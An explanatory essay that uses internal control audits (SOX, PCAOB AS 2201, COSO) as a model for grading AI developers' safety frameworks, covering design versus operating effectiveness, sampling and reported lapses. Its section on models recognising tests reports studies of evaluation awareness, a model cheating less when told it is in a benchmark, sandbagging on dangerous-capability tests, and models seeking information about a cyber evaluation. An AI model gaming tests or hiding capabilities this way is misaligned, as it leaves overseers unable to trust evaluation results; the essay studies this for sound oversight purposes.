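# Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness: internal control audits as a model for grading AI safety frameworks

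## Internal control audits and AI safety frameworks: the background

In an internal control audit, an outside accounting firm examines the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. US law requires most large listed companies to have one every year. The auditors ask whether the procedures they test would work if people carried them out as written, and separately whether people do carry them out. An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI systems sets out how it will keep severe risks from those systems, such as help with a biological weapon, to an acceptable level. The first frameworks appeared in 2023. Accounting rules don't cover them, but researchers who wanted to grade them asked nearly the same two questions: would the framework work if the developer followed it, and will the developer follow it?

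### What an internal control is

A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a specified failure. For example, a company where one clerk enters suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments might require a second person to approve each payment before the money leaves the bank. This rule is meant to prevent false or mistaken payments. The control objective is the outcome the rule is meant to secure, which here is that the company pays only what it owes.

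Accountants call this segregation of duties, which means splitting a task so that nobody controls all of it. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* gives two reasons why it works. Two people are less likely to collude than one person is to cheat alone, and less likely to make the same honest mistake than one person is to make it alone. The approval rule is a preventive control because it stops a bad payment before it happens. A detective control finds the bad payment afterwards. For example, someone who cannot make payments might compare the bank statement with the ledger every month.

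The approval rule can fail in two ways. Suppose it applies only to payments above $10,000. A dishonest clerk can split a false invoice for $30,000 into four payments of $7,500, and no approver will see them, even though everyone has followed the rule. Auditors call this a failure of design effectiveness. Now suppose the rule covers every payment, but the approver is busy at the end of the month and signs the whole batch without opening it. The rule is sound but nobody is carrying it out, which auditors call a failure of operating effectiveness. The two failures need different remedies, since lowering the threshold to zero won't help if the approver still doesn't read what she signs.

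Even a good system of internal control leaves some risk, because people make mistakes, controls cost money, and a finance chief may order the approver to sign. The Center for Audit Quality therefore refers to "reasonable" rather than absolute assurance. US securities law defines reasonable assurance as the degree that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs.

### How the US system arose

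In 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act placed a legal duty on US public companies to devise and maintain internal accounting controls. A duty like that needs a yardstick. The one that most US companies now use came from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative of several groups with an interest in the subject, which published its *Internal Control: Integrated Framework* in 1992 and revised it in 2013. Auditors call such a yardstick the control criteria. COSO treats internal control as a process that people carry out at every level, from the board down, and divides it into five components:

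- **Control environment:** the standards and structure that directors and senior managers set. In the payments example, it matters whether the finance chief treats approval as part of the job or as a nuisance.
- **Risk assessment:** working out what could go wrong and how badly, such as invented suppliers or duplicate invoices.
- **Control activities:** the specific actions that answer those risks. The two-person approval is one.
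- **Information and communication:** getting people what they need in order to act. An approver has to see the invoice as well as the amount.
- **Monitoring activities:** checking that all of this still works, for instance by pulling a sample of approvals twice a year.

The approval rule belongs to only one of the five components. A company can write excellent rules and still have poor internal control, because its managers despise the rules or because nobody checks whether people follow them.

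Two very large companies then failed. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, and WorldCom, a telephone company whose senior managers had ordered false entries in its books, followed in July 2002. That same month the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors.

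Section 404(a) of the Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting as of the end of each fiscal year and publish its conclusion in the annual report. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's accounts to attest to that assessment and report on it. The firm must do more than confirm that management carried out an assessment. As the PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* points out, another section of the Act calls for findings based on the auditor's own testing.

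According to the same guide, published in 2006, auditors had looked at internal controls for decades, but chiefly to plan their own work. When they found weak controls, they tested the accounts more heavily, or "audited around" the flaw, and the company had little reason to fix it. Publishing auditors' reports on the controls gave companies more reason to do so. The guide also cites the research firm Glass Lewis, which observed that companies disclosed many more control deficiencies as the deadline for the first auditors' reports approached, although many of their chief executives had already certified that the controls were effective. This fits the suspicion that people grade themselves generously, but it doesn't isolate the auditor's effect, because the new management assessments were arriving at the same time.

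Not every listed company needs the outside opinion. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262*, a copy of the current statute with a summary, 404(b) exempts "emerging growth companies", a category for newer public companies, and companies below the size classes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, calls accelerated and large accelerated filers. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to keep the requirement only for companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of reporting. By the SEC's estimate, reported in Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, the change would leave about 81% of reporting companies exempt, though they account for only about 6.5% of the market by value of public shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC in a comment letter that it should not adopt the proposal in its current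 form. The law firm Seyfarth, in *Less Is More?* (2026), describes the proposal as not yet final. The internal control audit is therefore not a settled model for other fields, even in the United States.

### The PCAOB and its standard

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation. Under the Act it is not a government agency, though the SEC appoints its five members and oversees its work. It registers the firms that audit public companies, writes the standards they must follow, inspects their audits and disciplines firms that fall short. Its standard for internal control audits is *AS 2201*.

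Under AS 2201, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's internal control over financial reporting is effective as a whole. It cannot be considered effective if it has even one material weakness. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. It can exist even when the accounts are correct, because the auditor is judging whether the controls would have caught an error. The auditor must use the same recognised control criteria as management, usually COSO's, so any disagreement between them is about whether the controls meet those criteria.

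An amended version of AS 2201 takes effect on 15 December 2026. The amendments change paragraph .09, on planning and supervising the audit, and add paragraph .99. They do not change the paragraphs on testing design and operation, so the two questions stay the same. The changes were due a year earlier, but the PCAOB (2025) postponed them together with QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. When the PCAOB amended QC 1000 in September 2026, it kept the December date.

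### What an AI safety framework is

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four components that such documents typically have. One standard worry, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, can illustrate them.

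In **risk identification**, the developer describes how its systems could lead to catastrophe and what level of risk it considers unacceptable. For example, it might describe a person with little training using a model to produce a dangerous pathogen, and state how much help from the model would be too much. In **risk assessment**, the developer gathers evidence about what a model can do, mostly through tests known as model evaluations, and sets thresholds for interpreting the results. In **risk mitigation**, it matches safeguards to levels of capability, such as filters that block certain answers or tighter security against theft of the model. It usually also sets "red lines", points at which it must halt and rethink before going further. **Risk governance** covers how the developer ensures that it follows its framework and keeps it up to date, for example by monitoring compliance and informing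 outsiders of test results.

AI safety frameworks address much greater harms than a misstated profit. Alaga and colleagues count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, though they admit this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Each developer decides for itself what level of risk is "acceptable", and, as Alaga and colleagues note, no universal standard exists.

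When Alaga and colleagues wrote, only four companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer. Another 13 had promised to follow by February 2025 under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks, with Meta and the South Korean company Naver among the newcomers. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has six signatories that had yet to publish one, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published new or fuller versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating of AI companies.

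AI safety frameworks change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. A grade for "Anthropic's framework" therefore means little unless the grader specifies the version.

### Why outsiders grade them

A developer writes its own framework, sets its own thresholds and mostly reports on its own compliance, so there is a clear case that someone else should assess it. Alaga and colleagues give several reasons for grading frameworks. Graders may find faults that the developer can then correct. Poor grades may embarrass a company into improving, and good ones may start a "race to the top", though Alaga and colleagues expect this mainly where the grades are public and seen as legitimate. Most members of the public cannot judge such technical documents, so a company can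 claim more for its framework than it delivers, a practice known as "safety washing".

Their remaining argument is that regulators need different skills depending on what the law prescribes. If a law prescribes a particular framework, the regulator has to check whether the company complies with it. If a law prescribes only a goal, such as keeping risk acceptable, the regulator has to judge whether the company's framework would achieve that goal.

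Early assessments suggest that AI safety frameworks have many weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found that a company which adopted every leading practice of its peers would still score only 54%, three times the median of about 18%. It also criticised vague commitments because they make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The Future of Life Institute judged even the fuller 2026 versions to have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions. Both assessments judged documents against the raters' own criteria, so a low score doesn't prove that a developer's actual practice is equally poor. But nobody can tell whether a commitment would work, or whether the company kept it, until the commitment is specific enough to check.

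### Two pairs of questions

Alaga and colleagues sort their criteria into three categories. Effectiveness covers whether the framework would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company adhered to it. Adherence covers whether the company will adhere to it, and assurance covers whether third parties can provide assurance on both points. The first two are similar to the auditor's categories of design effectiveness and operating effectiveness.

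| | Internal control auditor | Alaga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The rule as written | Would the controls do their job if people carried them out as prescribed? | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it? |
| What people do | Are people carrying out the controls as designed? | Will the company adhere to the framework? |

The two questions in the first row are closely alike. Both concern what would happen if people did what the document prescribes, and leave aside for now whether they do. Assurance has no row because a financial auditor doesn't ask about it separately. The audit itself provides assurance, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act determines who does the work and who supervises it. Alaga and colleagues, however, have to ask whether outsiders can provide any assurance. One of the three ways they propose of applying their rubric is an audit by a third party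 with access to confidential information and key staff.

People who grade AI safety frameworks could borrow a good deal from auditors, who have worked out what evidence each of their questions needs, how to treat a control that failed once in a hundred times, and when a fault is serious enough to change the verdict. But the two tasks can differ greatly even when they are described in similar words. A payment approval may happen thousands of times a year, while a developer's promise to halt at a red line may apply only once, or never. Auditors use control criteria that the company did not write, whereas an AI developer chooses its own level of acceptable risk. Answering "Will the company adhere" also requires a forecast, while auditors examine conduct that people can already inspect. It is therefore an open question whether the two are similar enough for graders to use auditors' methods as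 well as their vocabulary.

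## Design effectiveness: would the safeguards work if followed?

To test design effectiveness under paragraph .42 of the PCAOB's AS 2201, an auditor assumes that people with the necessary authority and competence carry out the company's controls as prescribed. The auditor then determines whether those controls would satisfy the company's control objectives and could effectively prevent or detect errors or fraud that might lead to a material misstatement.

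Assuming that the safeguards are followed excludes ordinary human failures from the assessment of design, such as an approver signing without reading or lacking the necessary training. The PCAOB also classes a lack of training as a failure of operation. But design and operation partly overlap. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), which warns auditors about common mistakes, tells them to consider the reviewer's competence and authority when judging the design of a management review. This makes sense, since a rule that gives the job to someone too junior to refuse the finance chief is a bad rule, however diligent that person is.

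A control objective usually relates to one claim in the accounts, such as that the company's debts to suppliers are real or that the list of them is complete. A control can serve one objective but not the other. For example, comparing invoices with deliveries helps show that the debts are real, but it won't reveal a debt for which no invoice arrived.

The standard for controls covers only material misstatements, meaning those large enough to matter to investors, so a control can let small errors through and still pass. But it must handle fraud as well as honest mistakes, and fraud is harder because a thief can study the rule and look for a way around it. The PCAOB tells auditors that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error.

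### How an auditor tests a design

The auditor begins with an account, such as payments to suppliers, and asks "what could go wrong?" The answer has to be specific. The PCAOB's alert describes an auditor who lists overstated revenue as a risk without working out how it might happen. That auditor has no good basis for choosing which controls to test.

She then learns how transactions start, who authorises them, and how the company processes and records them. She looks for the points where a material error or fraud could enter and identifies the control at each point. If a necessary control is missing, she has already found a design deficiency.

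A walkthrough is often the best way to do all this. The auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to the company's accounts, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. At each important step, she asks the staff what the procedure requires and how they handle other kinds of transaction. Under AS 2201, a walkthrough that combines such questions with observation and inspection of documents is ordinarily enough to evaluate design. PCAOB inspectors have found that some firms' walkthroughs fell short of this because the firms only checked that nothing significant had changed, or relied on what they knew from earlier years.

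### Matching an order, a delivery and an invoice

Suppose a wholesaler orders 100 pumps at $200 each. The warehouse records the delivery and the supplier sends an invoice for $20,000. Before the company pays, its computer compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice. Accountants call this a three-way match. The control objective is to pay only for goods the company ordered and received, at the agreed price.

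The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which it has since replaced, gives an example of an auditor testing such a system by trying to get past it. She tries to record a delivery that has no order, process the same invoice twice, and enter an invoice from a supplier who isn't on the company's list. The system blocks every attempt. The example presents these attempts as tests of whether the program operates properly, but each one also tests the design against a "what could go wrong?" question.

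Without the check for duplicates, the supplier could send the $20,000 invoice twice, by mistake or on purpose. Both copies would match the order and the delivery, so the company would pay $40,000 for $20,000 worth of pumps. The computer would have carried out the match correctly both times, but the company would have lacked a control it needed.

A control can also be too coarse. In the PCAOB's example, the system blocks an invoice only if it differs from the order by more than 10 pieces or $1,000. Some tolerance is sensible, because a small difference in postage shouldn't hold up a delivery. But if suppliers add $900 to each of 4,000 invoices in a year, the company loses $3.6 million without the system blocking any of them. If $2 million would be material for this company, the design is deficient. A company with 50 invoices a year would lose only $45,000, so the same tolerance might be adequate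 there.

Another control might make up for the weakness, since auditors judge controls in combination. The PCAOB's alert lists what makes a review precise enough to rely on. Reviewing revenue by product line is normally more precise than reviewing the company's total, and investigating small differences is more precise than investigating only those close to the material amount. Here, comparing each supplier's prices with its contract every month could reveal the extra $900, but comparing total spending with the annual budget probably wouldn't.

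### The same steps for an if-then commitment

Many commitments in AI safety frameworks take the form "if a model reaches capability X, we will apply safeguard Y before release". The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers.

For biological weapons, X might be the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and Y a filter that blocks answers on the subject. The risk is that the developer releases a model that gives such guidance and somebody uses it. An examiner could trace one model from training, through the evaluation and the decision to install the filter, to a user's request. She would find several conditions that must hold for the design to be sound.

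If the evaluation misses capability X, nobody installs the filter, even if every employee follows the framework. The timing of the evaluation also matters. In its alert, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a review happens often enough to catch errors before they become material. Similarly, a developer that tests a model in January and trains it further until June might miss an ability the model gained after the test.

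The threshold also has to be below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the developer will install the filter once a model answers 80% of a set of written virology questions correctly. The filter will come too late if a model that scores 60% can already help a novice in a laboratory. Alaga and colleagues describe efforts to connect evaluation results with such real-world abilities as still "nascent", so a developer may not know at what score a model becomes dangerous.

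The safeguard also has to reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the available methods have weaknesses. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but users may be able to restore it by pasting it into a conversation or training the model further. A model might also combine harmless information into dangerous knowledge. Filters that catch more dangerous requests tend to block more innocent ones. Attackers also learn, so a filter that was good enough at release might not be six months later.

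The commitment fails if any one of these three conditions fails. As an illustration, if each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold only about 73% of the time. The conditions may not be independent in practice, but even then the chance that all three hold cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one holds.

Finally, the safeguard has to be ready in time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards differ greatly in how long they take to build, and that some developers forecast risks to plan for this. A developer that keeps its promise will delay the release until the filter is ready. Alaga and colleagues therefore treat timing as a question of adherence, and ask whether the necessary science will exist by the time a commitment requires it. But delaying a release doesn't remove the risks from a model that already exists. Thieves could steal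 it, or it could cause trouble during testing. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* mentions an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to obtain information about it. A commitment that applies only at release has no control for these earlier risks, just as the wholesaler had no control for duplicate invoices.

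### Credibility and robustness

Alaga and colleagues divide effectiveness into two criteria, credibility and robustness. Credibility is how likely the framework is to work if the company follows it. To judge it, they suggest that graders look for clear causal pathways from the commitments to an acceptable level of risk, empirical evidence for those pathways, and agreement among relevant experts. The chain from evaluation to filter is one such pathway. Following current best practice isn't enough to earn a high grade for credibility. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

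Robustness is how well the framework allows for uncertainty, and it has four indicators:

- **Safety margins:** the developer acts earlier or more strongly than it thinks necessary, for example by installing the filter at a score of 40%.
- **Redundancies:** it uses several complementary methods, such as a filter, training the model to refuse, and checks on users' identity.
- **Stress testing:** it imagines how the framework could fail, or invites outsiders to attack its assumptions.
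- **Revisions:** it updates the framework as it learns more.

The auditor's question "what could go wrong?" resembles stress testing, but the two approaches treat redundancy quite differently. Under AS 2201, if one control is enough to address a risk, auditors need not test redundant ones unless redundancy is itself a control objective. Alaga and colleagues value redundancy because safety methods are new and some will probably fail. Extra layers help less if they share a weakness, which is why the Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards together as well as one at a time. Extra layers can also cost more than the risk reduction is worth, and Alaga and colleagues tell graders to take this into account.

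### Why a walkthrough is not enough

Financial auditors can rely on walkthroughs because they already know a great deal about how controls work. The objectives of financial controls are fairly settled, whereas each AI developer sets its own safety objectives. Companies have long matched invoices with deliveries, and when this check misses an error, a later count or a complaint often reveals the loss. An auditor can therefore focus on whether a company has the right checks in the right places, without running an experiment to show that matching can catch an overcharge.

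A walkthrough at an AI developer could also reveal that nobody passes the evaluation results to the person who decides on release, or that the filter covers one product but not another. But it could not show that the filter would stop a determined user, because that is a causal claim that hardly anyone has had the chance to test.

Developers can test parts of the claim by paying outside experts to attack the filter. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the results err on the side of caution. These tests show how hard it is to get a forbidden answer, but not how many people would go on to make a pathogen with it, and nobody can run an experiment to find that out. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that scientific evidence will often not exist yet and that evidence from other fields may not carry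 over. They treat expert agreement as a weaker substitute, since experts may be biased.

A year without a catastrophe is also poor evidence that a safety framework prevented one. The PCAOB's alert similarly cautions auditors that they cannot infer that a control works just because the accounts contain no errors, and must test the control directly.

### When models recognise the test

Researchers have begun to study closely whether evaluations measure what they are meant to measure. A model may recognise that it is in a test ("evaluation awareness") and act differently as a result. The PCAOB's older standard lets an auditor test an automated match with a single item, because a computer "is deemed to operate in a systematic manner". An examiner can't assume this about a model whose answers depend on whether it appears to be in a test.

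In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of 746 interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. However, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show that models can tell tests from real use, but not that they would notice unprompted or behave differently if they did.

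Other evidence suggests that some models do behave differently when they are aware of a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

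The direction seems to vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% against 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, tests could make such a model look more honest than it is.

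OpenAI researchers found the opposite when they compared six models on a test of respecting warnings with similar cases from real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their performance depended most on what they thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test and the real cases match only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

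These studies concern how models behave, but the if-then commitment depends on what a model can do. The greater worry for that commitment is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities. Kumari reports that Anthropic considers this possible, whether a person instructs the model to do it or the model does it on its own. This warning does not establish that a dangerous model has evaded detection this way.

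Still, a grader should not assume that the evaluation will detect X. She also cannot correct the score by a fixed amount, because the score might be too high or too low. Li and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easily models recognise each test and publish that measurement beside the results. A developer could also install the filter on every new model regardless of the score. The design would then not depend on the evaluation, but the filter would block some harmless questions on models that never needed it.

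## Operating effectiveness: were the safeguards carried out?

A developer might have a good filter, a reliable evaluation and a sensible threshold, and still release a model unprotected because an engineer forgot to switch the filter on. Auditors look for failures like this when they test operating effectiveness. The PCAOB tells them, in paragraph .44 of AS 2201, to determine whether a control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so effectively.

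Authority and competence matter because someone can go through every step of a control without performing it effectively. Suppose the person who approves payments goes on holiday for two weeks and a trainee signs in her place. He opens every invoice, as the rule requires, but he doesn't know which suppliers are genuine and wouldn't dare refuse the finance chief. Every payment is signed, but the control does not operate effectively while she is away. At an AI developer, staff might run an evaluation on time but lack the skill to get the model to perform at its best, or a safety officer might sign off a release that she had no power to stop.

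Auditors test whether a control is carried out by asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control themselves. A walkthrough of one payment may be enough if the control carries little risk. Often the auditor needs more cases, because an approver who reads every invoice in March may sign whole batches unread in December.

### Turning commitments into controls

An examiner at an AI developer first has to decide what to check. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe three ways an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its framework. The reviewer could assess the developer against the text as written, turn the text into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into processes and judge how mature they are.

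A list of controls is closest to what auditors use. A promise to test every model for biological capabilities before release might become four controls: the product team tells the safety team about every planned release, evaluators run the agreed tests on the version that will go out, a named officer reads the results and signs before launch, and an engineer checks that the filter is on in every product. Each control should leave a dated record, so an examiner can find out when somebody failed to carry it out. A promise to take biological risks seriously can't be broken down this way, because nobody could say what would count as failing to keep it.

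Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. They count this as a benefit of reviews, but it makes measurement harder, much as evaluation awareness does in models. An examiner can partly avoid the problem by inspecting records from before staff knew she was coming. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable to companies.

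### When a control fails once

A deviation is a single instance in which someone did not carry out a control as prescribed. Under paragraph .48, a control can have deviations and still be effective, because internal control never provides absolute assurance. But when the auditor finds deviations, she has to consider whether the control is riskier than she thought, whether she needs more evidence, and whether the control is effective.

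An auditor might check 59 payments and find one that nobody approved. If the approver missed it on the day the office moved, the auditor might test more payments and still pass the control, but if the approver had stopped checking that supplier months ago, many other payments probably went unapproved too. It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. Five unapproved payments in a small sample are a serious warning, whereas five approved ones are quite likely even if the approver skips one payment in ten.

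Under paragraph .52, tests provide more evidence when they cover a longer period or are done closer to the date of management's assessment, which is the end of the company's fiscal year. Auditors often can't do all their testing in the last few weeks, so they may test at an interim date and then update the results, which accountants call rolling forward.

Suppose the auditor has tested approvals from January to September and the year ends in December. How much more evidence she needs depends on the control's risk, its test results, the strength of the evidence she already has, the length of the gap, and whether anything significant may have changed since September. If there is little risk that the control has stopped working, asking the staff may be enough. If the company replaced its payment software in November, she will have to look at the new system.

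Paragraph .53 would be a poor rule to copy for AI. Under it, an auditor doesn't have to test a faulty control for her opinion on internal control if the company replaced it before the end of the year and the new one has run long enough for her to test. This makes sense for accounts, because the company can still correct an error before it publishes them. But if a developer leaves a filter off in February, switching it on in March cannot take back the answers its model gave in February. An examiner of AI safeguards therefore needs to cover the whole period, as some other kinds of audit report do.

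### How many clean results are enough

Paragraph .54 contains only the general rule that more extensive testing provides more evidence, but probability theory can quantify it. If people fail to carry out a control in a proportion p of cases, an auditor who tests n cases chosen at random will find no deviations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true deviation rate were 5%, she would find none in ten cases about 60% of the time, so ten clean results provide little evidence that the rate is lower. With 59 cases, she would find none only 4.8% of the time.

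If she wants confidence C that the deviation rate is below p, and she finds no deviations, she needs at least this many tests:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show that a control's deviation rate is below 5%, an auditor needs 59 tests with no deviations at 95% confidence, or 45 at 90%. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 5% or more, this method would wrongly pass the control at most one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 tests with no deviations. If the sample contains one deviation, the auditor needs 93 tests rather than 59 to support the 5% limit at 95% confidence.

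The formula holds only if the auditor draws cases at random from a complete list and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Neither condition is safe to assume at an AI developer. After three security incidents involving Anthropic's models, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives, asked the company in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. An auditor would ask the same questions, because even 141,006 runs provide no direct evidence about a type of evaluation that the review left out.

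Failures can also cluster. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk, though to no higher than "low".

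The filters did not check these 133 million exchanges, most of which may have been harmless. The gap was a failure of operation if Anthropic's procedures called for filters on the contractors' channel, and a failure of design if they did not. Either way, it would be misleading to count 133 million independent deviations, because all the exchanges went through one channel. Random sampling could easily miss such a gap. If contractors accounted for a hypothetical 1% of all exchanges, a random sample of 59 would include none of theirs about 55% of the time. It would be better to confirm once that the filter is on in every channel, and to check again whenever someone changes the settings.

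### A release gate used six times a year

Many of the most important controls at an AI developer operate too rarely for sampling. If a developer releases six models a year and promises that a safety officer will approve the evaluation results before each release, an examiner can inspect all six approvals. If the records are genuine and in order, she knows that the developer kept this promise every time that year. A financial auditor who checks 59 payments out of several thousand learns less, because the rest go unchecked.

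However, the six approvals are much weaker evidence about the seventh. If they are like six random draws from a process with some underlying deviation rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%, the rate at which six clean results would occur only 5% of the time. The true rate may well be far lower, but six clean results cannot rule out a high one. A developer that skipped the check at random in one release out of three would still have a perfect year about 9% of the time. At six releases a year, collecting 59 releases would take nearly ten years.

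Even the 39% limit assumes that the chance of a deviation is the same at every release, past and future. This is plausible for a payment system that nobody has altered, but doubtful for AI developers, because they keep revising their safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026, so an examiner who had tested the company's controls in June would have needed to find out what had changed before applying her results to later releases.

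Some of the changes are large. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it. A perfect record of keeping a binding promise would be weak evidence of how managers will use their discretion. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also preparing another version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

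An examiner also cannot count on six releases a year. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models.

Differences between the releases may also matter more than their number. If all six models scored far below the danger threshold, the officer had no reason to refuse any of them. Her six signatures would then show that she read the results, but not that she would block a model that scored above the threshold while a competitor was about to launch.

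### Forecasting adherence

There are so few cases that predicting a developer's conduct requires other evidence, such as who does the work and what happens to them if they refuse to approve a release. Alaga and colleagues group this kind of evidence under adherence, which they divide into feasibility (how difficult the commitments are to meet), compliance (how likely the company is to comply) and empowerment (whether the people responsible are able to do the job). Some of the nine indicators for these criteria closely resemble the "authority and competence" in paragraph .44. Others belong to the control environment, which directors and senior managers set.

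| Criterion | Indicator | Closest idea in an internal control audit |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments | None in paragraph .44 |
| Feasibility | In-house competence | Competence |
| Feasibility | Resources the company allocates | Control environment |
| Compliance | Clear ownership of the work | Authority |
| Compliance | Incentives to comply | Control environment |
| Compliance | Monitoring of compliance | Monitoring, a separate COSO component |
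| Compliance | Oversight by specific people or teams | Control environment |
| Empowerment | Access to resources | Competence and authority, in part |
| Empowerment | Autonomy from competing interests | Authority |

The match on competence is quite close. Alaga and colleagues allow a company to make up for missing skills by working with outsiders, and the PCAOB similarly lets auditors consider the combined competence of a company's staff and the third parties who help them. The closest equivalent to authority is autonomy, which for Alaga and colleagues includes protecting the people who implement a framework from interference by, for example, the product team. Without that protection, they could be in the same position as the trainee who wouldn't dare refuse the finance chief.

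Unlike the other factors, difficulty has little parallel in internal control audits. An auditor rarely has to ask whether it is possible to compare an invoice with an order, but an AI developer may promise a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

Adherence in the rubric is a forecast, so a developer could do well on all nine indicators despite having missed a deadline last week. Another might have weak oversight and poor incentives but have kept every promise so far, perhaps because none has yet been difficult to keep. The indicators leave room for a company's record, since a history of similar work suggests competence and monitoring should reveal how often staff comply, but none directly measures which commitments the company kept last year. Alaga and colleagues put audits of implementation, which would show this, under assurance. A grader should therefore report past adherence separately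 and use it as one piece of evidence for expected adherence.

### The shortfalls that Anthropic reported

There is little public evidence of whether developers have followed their safety frameworks, and some of it comes from the developers themselves. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published the results of a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company listed four areas in which it had not met the full letter of the policy.

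The clearest lapse was that Anthropic completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It explained that the delay had allowed its teams to produce better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. An auditor would record a slight deviation and also examine the remedy, because Anthropic changed the rule to fit the practice. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also gives a model twice as long to gain a dangerous ability between them, so the change reopens the question of whether the safeguard is well designed.

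Anthropic had also replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. It believed the new tasks were better, but on one reading of an ambiguous passage, it should have updated the policy as well. It resolved the ambiguity in the new version of the policy and said it would clarify such passages proactively in future.

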